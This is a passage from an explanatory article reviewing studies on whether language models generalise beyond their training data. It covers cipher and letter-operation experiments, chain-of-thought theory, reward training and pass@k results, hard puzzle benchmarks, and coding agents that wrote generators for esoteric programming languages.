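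For o1, the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. If every word in a list began with "i", o1 was worse at sorting the list into reverse alphabetical order than into the usual order. On shift ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was likely text, but did worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the message was unlikely text. The Bayesian argument would predict this, since familiarity can affect the answer only when the model's working leaves some doubt.

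No one appears to have published a repeat of the whole experiment on the large models of 2025 and 2026, but several studies cover parts of it. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to decode English words and nonsense words.

| Shift | English words decoded | Nonsense words decoded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

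A shift of 3 is the most common of these online, and Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of some English words. The results in the table support this, because the common shift helped only with English. They also suggest that GPT-4o had a weak general procedure, since it decoded about a third of the nonsense texts at every shift. In another test, Musawi and Lu asked it to write a table of letter pairs before answering. Every valid table it wrote was correct, but with a shift of 3 it got only 6% of the nonsense texts right, so it knew the rule but failed to apply it letter by letter. With only 25 texts of each type per shift, small differences between the rows mean little.

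Rare shifts have become much less of an obstacle. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which covers every shift from 1 to 25, OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98.4% of the words at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 0.8% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. But all the words were likely strings of letters, so the study doesn't show whether o3-mini could also decode unlikely ones. Its score fell to 24.6% when the prompt asked it to choose a strategy first, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

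Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, but each model clearly preferred some shifts, and the preferences differed between models. This shows that these small models have built-in expectations about the task, though this test did not measure how often they lead to wrong answers on real messages.

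### Training models from scratch on letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, generated all their models' training data themselves, so they knew exactly what it covered. In their environment, DataAlchemy, a problem consists of a short string of letters and labels for the operations to apply to it. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and "move" takes the first letter to the end. For APPL with the labels "rotate, move", the model should write first NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

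Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. On combinations of operations they had trained on, the models got both the intermediate string and the answer right every time. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got both right 0.01% of the time. When the test included an operation absent from training, they never got both right.

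Even the 0.01% came from a coincidence. For 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%), such as ANAN, rotating and moving give the same result, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the intermediate strings and the answers separately.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
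|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–move, move–rotate, move–move | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–move | move–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| move–rotate | rotate–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, a model given APPL correctly writes NCCY. A second rotation should turn this back into APPL, but the model follows the nearest pattern from training, rotate–move, and answers CCYN. In the third row, it should first move a letter and write PPLA. It rotates instead, as it did in training, and still reaches the right answer because the order of these two operations does not matter. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this explanation by adding an operation that reverses the string. Moving then reversing gives a different result from reversing then moving, and models trained on one order got every intermediate string and answer wrong on the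 other.

Changing the length reduced accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on every string of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four. Models trained only on two-step problems could not solve one-step problems.

A model that has never seen "move" cannot know what the label means, and neither could a person, so the 0% on new operations doesn't measure reasoning. The failure on new pairs is more serious, because the models had seen both operations in both positions. But the training data allowed a shortcut. In the first row of the table, every problem that began with "rotate" continued with "move", so a model could ignore the second label in those problems. With dozens of operations, "rotate" would come before many different second steps, and the model would have to read the label.

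Performance recovered quickly when Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of the unseen pair in further training. A share of about 0.00015 was enough, which would be about 69 of the 456,976 four-letter strings. They take this as more evidence that success depends on similar patterns in the training data. The result can also support the opposing view, because a model that generalizes from a few dozen examples to hundreds of thousands of strings must already have learned most of what it needs. Performance recovered much less when the strings themselves were unfamiliar, with the same letters in a very different order.

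### What the mathematical bound shows

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that limits how badly a model can do on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × TV + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Risk is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss on one problem, and n is the number of training examples. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The last term accounts for the random choice of training examples. With B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.012.

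Suppose the distance is 0.6 and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so B = 1. The middle term is then 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. Since the error rate cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no information about it whenever the distance is 0.5 or more.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The proof allows for losses between −B and B, but a loss is never negative, so B × TV is enough and the middle term falls to 0.6. This is still only an upper limit. In the DataAlchemy tests on new pairs, no test problem could occur in training, so the distance is 1 and even the tighter bound allows every answer to be wrong. A model that made no errors would also satisfy the bound, so it does not predict failure outside the training distribution.

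The proof also has a gap. The last term is valid for a model chosen before the examples are drawn, but training fits the model to those examples. Measuring the first risk on separate examples from the same distribution would fix this.

A second theorem does predict that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of new elements in a problem. But its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which is close to assuming that accuracy depends on what the training data covered.

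### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues have two replies to the objection that small models trained on two or three letter operations reveal little about models trained on a large part of everything people have written. The pattern was the same across their range of model sizes, and it also appeared when they fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the same puzzles. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs. On a new pair, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct 0.01%, and both scored zero with new operations.

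The objection concerns the variety of the training data more than the size of the model, so neither reply fully answers it. Training a larger model on narrow data does not test the effect of variety. Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on a few pairs can also teach it to repeat those pairs, regardless of what it could do before. A fairer test would be to explain the operations to the model in plain words, without fine-tuning it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language.

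Everyone interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) agreed that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further, saying that Apple's Tower of Hanoi results were wrong and came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University still thinks that current models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning.

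The objection also partly supports the coverage account. If broad training helps mainly because it leaves fewer problems unfamiliar, a model could do very well in practice and still fail on the few that remain unfamiliar. DataAlchemy is good evidence that next-token training on narrow data can produce narrow shortcuts, even when a simple general rule fits the same data, but it cannot show how much variety in the data would make a model learn the rule instead.

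### Familiar tasks with new numbers or new rules

Researchers can test large models more directly by rewriting tasks the models already do well. If a model has learned the method, changing the details should make little difference. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a well-known test of school-level maths, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

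Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of these models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. After they accounted for some problems being harder than others in every version, the change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and when they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed the effect when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its main weakness was probably calculation. Only two models seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training data.

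This considerably weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With 100 original problems, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also tested only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a newer study, applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems at increasing strength. Irrelevant information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording.

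Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method unchanged. A harder test changes the rules so that the familiar method gives the wrong answer. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and found substantial drops in accuracy, according to the summary in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026). *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar test, in which one problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems with altered premises, and one with 3 billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. In the order-of-operations example, the model used the standard order instead of the new one.

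Larger models can follow changed rules when the task is easy. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on football shootouts in which, for instance, a team scores by missing the net or the lowest score wins. The model had to read a short commentary and name the winner, which required no more counting than the normal game. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, were right every time, while models not trained to reason averaged around 90%. A perfect score on such a simple task does not show that the reasoning models would follow strange rules in a long problem.

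*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) measures how far models' accuracy falls on questions about a database when some of its facts are changed to contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall on questions that only required looking up one entry. It fell by 10.1 percentage points on questions of medium difficulty and by 18.9 points on the hardest, which required combining tables or longer reasoning. Stronger models handled long questions better, but they still lost accuracy when the facts changed.

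The comparison with the unaltered database is needed to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 on open-ended questions about the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. Without equally difficult questions about the real world, we cannot tell whether unfamiliarity or difficulty kept those scores low. The database test uses questions of the same form for both versions, and the growing gap between the results resembles o1's results on the cipher. In both cases the model could follow an unfamiliar rule or fact when the work was easy, but familiar patterns had more influence as the work became harder.

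## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

OpenAI's o1 handled rare ciphers far better than GPT-4 had, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the reversed football rules without a mistake. Both are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. If that training only makes models more reliable at things they learned in pretraining, the coverage account still mostly holds. The general-method account gains support if it lets them solve problems that no stage of training covered.

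### How written steps add computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the one below, so a network with 40 layers can perform at most 40 steps in sequence before it produces the next token. It can process every position in the text in parallel, but a longer prompt does not add to those 40 steps.

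Some problems require more sequential steps as they grow. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no fixed number of layers can find the final cup for lists of every length. With a chain of thought, the model writes the ball's position after each swap, and the software feeds that token back in as input. The network then needs only the last position and the next swap to write the next position. Each new token involves another pass through all 40 layers, so 1,000 tokens allow up to 40,000 layer operations in sequence.

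Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove how much intermediate reasoning steps expand the range of problems a transformer can solve for an input of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with a working memory of about log n bits |
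| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the ball |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their proof imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. The network writes one token for each step of the machine, and the token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the network adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position on the tape. It then looks back for the last symbol written at that position and applies the rule table. If CoT(t) stands for the problems a transformer can solve by writing t tokens, the result is

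TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left side means that a transformer can do with t tokens anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. The right side holds because a computer can imitate the transformer while storing little more than the t tokens.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its chain of thought. So even if a language model only ever continues text, as Roitblat assumes, this does not restrict what it can compute, provided it can write enough text before answering.

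A model can also take extra steps in its internal state instead of in text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that run the same layers repeatedly on their internal state, and cites a proof that these looped networks can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought does in the same number of rounds. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) presents a looped network built to solve sudoku, with only 800,000 parameters. It runs four layers 16 times before each decision and solved 99.9% of a set of hard puzzles. A version trained with a single run through the layers solved 48%.

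### From a possible method to a learned one

Merrill and Sabharwal choose the network's parameters by hand, whereas in practice they have to be learned through training. They point out that their upper limits also apply to learning, since a network cannot learn a method it cannot represent. But they add that their positive results do not guarantee that a network will learn the method in training. The DataAlchemy models, for instance, had the capacity to rotate a string twice but learned a shortcut instead. The construction also assumes an idealized form of attention, a slightly altered network design and numbers that become more precise as the text gets longer. Even where the theory applies, a chain of n² tokens for a 1,000-token problem would be a million tokens long.

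What a model learns depends partly on whether its training examples include the working. Davis and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to write completed sudoku grids without any working. After training on 1,000 hard puzzles, it solved none of 256 new ones, even with 32 attempts at each. On the first attempt, versions trained on easier grids solved 98.6% of puzzles with one blank cell, 55.9% with 16 blanks and 8.7% with 32. Such a model must fill the first blank before it can write down any deductions. The looped network solved 96.5% of hard puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, so that many can be enough for a network with a suitable design.

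Models trained on examples that include the reasoning can learn habits that carry over to other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long chains of thought for Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The game contains no programming or science, yet Qwen3-14B's score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, its score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, whereas training on varied mathematics solutions without a chain of thought raised it only to 17.0%.

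Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up general procedures such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. This is some of the better evidence for the general-method account, but Qwen3's pretraining data may already have contained many chains of thought that use these procedures. If so, the game only prompted the model to use what it had already learned. Weaker models gained much less and tended to copy the length of the chains without the benefit. Long chains of thought also made the trained models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

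### How reward training works

Reward training needs no worked examples, only problems and a checker that gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the training program calculates

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

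If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to that attempt's advantage, so faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer gets the full reward.

When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes, the model then learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group of eight in 1,250 will contain a success. Reward training is therefore least effective on the problems the model is least able to solve.

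### Whether rewards create new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before reward training than after it.

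In a longer experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
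| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning helped about as much on new problems as on the training problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 fell on both. During those later steps, the model was mostly becoming more reliable on the training problems themselves.

Yue and colleagues also listed which of the 30 AIME problems each version of a model could solve at all. The original solved 23, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In one set of programming problems, the trained version solved only one that the original had missed.

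Some of the original model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems the original model had solved, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also claim that the original model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. It consists partly of the probabilities the original model assigned to the trained model's answers, which they measured on only two problems.

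The dispute also depends on what counts as already having an ability. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some small probability, so in principle it can already produce any solution. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce one too, but reply that their models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. That limit is sensible for studying what a model learned in pretraining. Reward training still greatly helps someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt, even if pass@256 stays the same.

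Cai and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis. In their experiments on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then found the problems that each model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and applied reward training. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. This result is as much evidence for Yue and colleagues' view as against it, because they had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can widen the range of problems a model solves.

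In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a teacher. Their software generates new puzzles throughout training, with more of the types that the model solves only some of the time. On a dice task the model scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline method whose progress had stalled. The tests used difficulty levels that had not appeared in training. This shows that reward training can improve a model much more when it keeps receiving suitable problems, but the scores do not show whether the original model would have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

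### A study that controlled every stage of training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on generated arithmetic problems, so they knew what the pretraining data contained. Software generates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story on a topic such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so a lucky guess at the answer doesn't count.

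Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, these models could solve some problems with 11–14 operations but almost none with 15–20. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on 200,000 examples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

On problems with 2–10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the range of the training problems. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, training with rewards on 11–14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the improvement extended to problems with 15–20 operations. There were no such gains when the training problems were already familiar or much too hard.

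Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier findings. Studies that found no new abilities mostly used standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that did find them, including one by Yuan and colleagues on chaining functions in new ways, used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covered. The explanation fits the evidence well, although nobody can check what the commercial pretraining data covered.

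A separate experiment tested whether the skill transferred to a new story setting. Pretraining included problems of every length in a familiar setting but only two-operation problems in the new one. Reward training then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer. At 1%, it transferred even to 20-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Many correct solutions to the longer problems had a structure unlike those in the familiar setting, so the models were not only copying old solutions with new nouns.

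This result partly supports each account. A model that had seen only two-operation problems in a setting learned to solve ones ten times as long, which is inconsistent with the strict coverage account. But it needed some exposure to that setting first, and if the shares count tokens, 0.1% of 10 billion is still 10 million tokens. The new problems also used familiar operations, in longer combinations and different stories. The result doesn't show whether reward training can teach a model an operation or concept it has never seen, or whether it prepares an agent for a changed environment.

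Models sometimes did better when part of the computing budget for reward training went to further next-token training instead. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed budget between the two, using problems with 11–14 operations for both. A mixture beat reward training alone by 10.8% on problems with 15–20 operations. Single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11–14 operations was highest when most of the budget went to next-token training, but the longest problems benefited from more reward training. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4–5% to single-attempt accuracy on the longest problems.

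### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

How much longer chains of thought help depends on the difficulty of the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, is the source of the Tower of Hanoi results that Marcus discusses. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly, using four puzzles that were made harder by adding discs, checkers, blocks or passengers. The direct models did as well or better on easy versions and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium versions, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models can handle harder problems before failing completely, but have the same basic limits.

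*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that some failures came from limits on output length and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It adds that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but follows one short rule, while a puzzle with a short solution may require a long search.

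The objections weaken the claim about basic limits, but they do not explain all the failures. At roughly ten tokens a move, 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, so a failure there might only reflect the limit on output length. Eight discs would take about 2,500 tokens, well within what these models can write, yet Claude almost never solved that version.

Later work confirms that limits on length can distort a test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 leading models with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores kept rising on several tests, including advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, and newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens. But the models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs the software told them whether each answer was right, so those scores are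 closer to pass@k than to reliability on a single attempt.

### Hard sudoku and mazes in 2026

Leading models still failed at some kinds of puzzle in 2026. In April, Davis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 on 200 puzzles of each of three kinds, and none of the models solved any. The puzzles were sudokus from Sudoku-Extreme, which demand long chains of deduction; mazes from Maze-Hard, where the task is to mark a shortest path of at least 110 steps on a 30-by-30 grid; and Snowflake puzzles, a variant of sudoku played on joined hexagons.

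A test in October gave three newer models 50 puzzles of each kind. Each model ran at a high reasoning setting and could use up to 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle. The prompts offered no tools, so a model had to search for the solution in its chain of thought.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme solved | Cost per puzzle | Maze-Hard solved | Cost per maze | Snowflake solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
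| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $1.02 | 26% | $0.29 | 100% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | $1.42 | 26% | $0.60 | 100% | $0.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | $0.19 | 12% | $0.12 | 96% | $0.03 |

With only 50 puzzles, each sudoku score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is far too small to explain the rise from zero, since a model that fails 200 puzzles in a row probably has a success rate below 1.5%. It is less clear how much of the rise came from better models. Davis and colleagues do not report the reasoning settings used in April, and three models scoring exactly zero on three different tests may mean the setup was restrictive. The Snowflake results are not directly comparable, because the April puzzles came from an earlier generator with one fixed layout per size and included easier puzzles with extra digits filled in.

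In the October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of the 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and service errors ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Without those puzzles, the scores would be 75% for Claude, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for GPT-6.1 Sol, though the excluded puzzles were probably among the harder ones. Most of the wrong grids repeated a digit in a row, column or box, an error that a quick check would reveal. GPT-6.1 Sol submitted 12 such grids, GPT-6 Astra 4 and Claude 3.

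On Maze-Hard, each model gave between 14 and 21 paths that reached the goal but were longer than necessary. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed grids, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. These copying errors reveal little about whether the model had found the path, but they still make the answers useless.

The looped sudoku network does much better on the kind of puzzle it was trained for. After 13 minutes of training on one processor, using 1,000 puzzles and rearranged versions of them, it solved 99.99% of more than 400,000 test puzzles. It is specialized, however, and an adapted version solved only about 36% of ARC puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples.

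For these sudoku puzzles, the amount of search needed mattered more than how familiar the board was, as the general-method account predicts. Ordinary sudoku is surely common in the language models' training data, but the models failed on between 32% and 56% of the hard ones. They solved nearly all of the October Snowflake puzzles, even though each had its own randomly generated layout that they are unlikely to have seen. This is only a mild test of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because the prompt lists every group of cells that must hold different digits, and the reasoning that follows is the same as in ordinary sudoku.

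## How agents handle unfamiliar tools and changed conditions

The language models had no tools in the sudoku and maze tests. An agent can write and test a program before it answers, which may let it turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. But an agent depends on its surroundings, and a change it wasn't told about can make its plan fail.

### Ordinary problems in strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five programming languages that hardly anyone uses for real work. Its 80 short problems range from adding two numbers to splitting a number into its prime factors. A program solves a problem only if its output is exactly right on all six tests.

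Brainfuck, the best known of the five languages, has eight commands. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Four commands move left or right along the row and add or subtract 1, two read and write a character, and a pair of brackets repeats whatever is between them until the current cell is 0. The language has no variables or functions. Even adding 5 and 7 takes several steps, because the program reads the digits as the character codes 53 and 55. It has to subtract 48 from each, add the results, split 12 into a 1 and a 2, and turn both back into characters. The answer to 999 + 1 is too large to store as a number in one cell.

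Of the other four languages, Befunge-98 lays out a program as a grid of characters, and the computer moves around it up, down, left and right. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and "a big big cat" stands for the number 4.

The problems themselves were easy for the models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one problem per language. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the rare languages, solving 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem in the rare languages beyond the 20 easiest.

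Every prompt included a description of the language. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 got its 11.2% when software ran its programs and sent back the errors and expected outputs, for up to five rounds. Without feedback, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.5% across the five languages with one attempt and only 2.5% with eight, which suggests that it lacked the ability and was not just unreliable.

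### Whether rarity explains the low scores

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. In May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub listed 684,596 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. The scores could instead be low because programs in these languages are harder to write. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone would not explain such low scores, since AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and found new algorithms. This reply is weak because a system can be good at mathematics and still lose track of its position in a program with thousands of plus signs and brackets. They accept that settling the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as inventing a language and training some models on more of it than others.

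The project counts do not fit the explanation well either. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 (125 compared with 86), yet every model scored zero in Whitespace, and the highest scores were in Befunge-98. The errors point to a more specific obstacle in Whitespace, where no model produced a valid program because the models kept adding visible text such as English introductions. By contrast, most of GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs were valid code that crashed or gave the wrong output.

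Two details suggest that the models' score of zero in Whitespace is weak evidence about their reasoning. Sharma and Chopra describe Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters, but report that their interpreter, the software that runs the programs, rejected any program containing such characters. They also list three of the 80 problems as the worked examples for Whitespace. If those problems counted towards the score, a model could have reached 3.75% by copying the examples, but none did.

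One of the two researchers solved most of the problems using only the descriptions in the prompts and the interpreter. This shows that the descriptions contain enough information. But the researcher could test and correct a program until it worked, while the models had at most five rounds. There are no results for other people.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

A follow-up in June 2026 gave models much more freedom to test their programs. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, ran six agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, with a command line, an interpreter it could run without limit, and files it could reuse across problems. It had three graded submissions per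 problem, and the results did not reveal the test inputs or expected outputs.

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four unfamiliar languages, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. All six scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real Python projects, so their skill with a familiar language was a poor guide to how they would handle a new one.

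The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare language instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. Nothing in their instructions suggested this. Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten code, which failed. It then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck, and its next submission, 24,500 characters long, passed all six tests. It used the library for the rest of the session.

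The library keeps track of the current cell, so the agent can refer to cells by name. If the program is at cell 2 and has to add 3 to cell 6, the library writes four ">" commands and three "+" commands. It stores each decimal digit in a separate cell, which gets around the limit of 255, and it has routines for copying, comparing and branching. The agent can therefore do much of the work of solving a Brainfuck problem in Python.

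Before trying the first Whitespace problem, Opus wrote an 84-line translator that turns readable instructions such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Producing invisible characters stopped being a serious obstacle for most of the agents. Even Haiku, which solved only 4 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, solved 65 in Whitespace.

Opus also combined its tools in new ways. In a separate session with looser rules, it had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, the smallest number divisible by both. It already had a routine for the greatest common divisor, so it used the formula lcm(a, b) = a / gcd(a, b) × b. When the layout of the cells became too complicated, it switched to a simpler division method.

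### Taking the generators away

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues repeated the Brainfuck test with the two strongest agents but forbade them from using programs to write the code. Opus solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The generators did not have to be written in Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust generators, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

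The researchers enforced the ban by removing the command line, which also took away its other uses, so losing the generators may not account for the whole drop. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems without a generator, compared with at most 5 in the original test, so other differences between the tests must have helped as well.

### Written advice and working code

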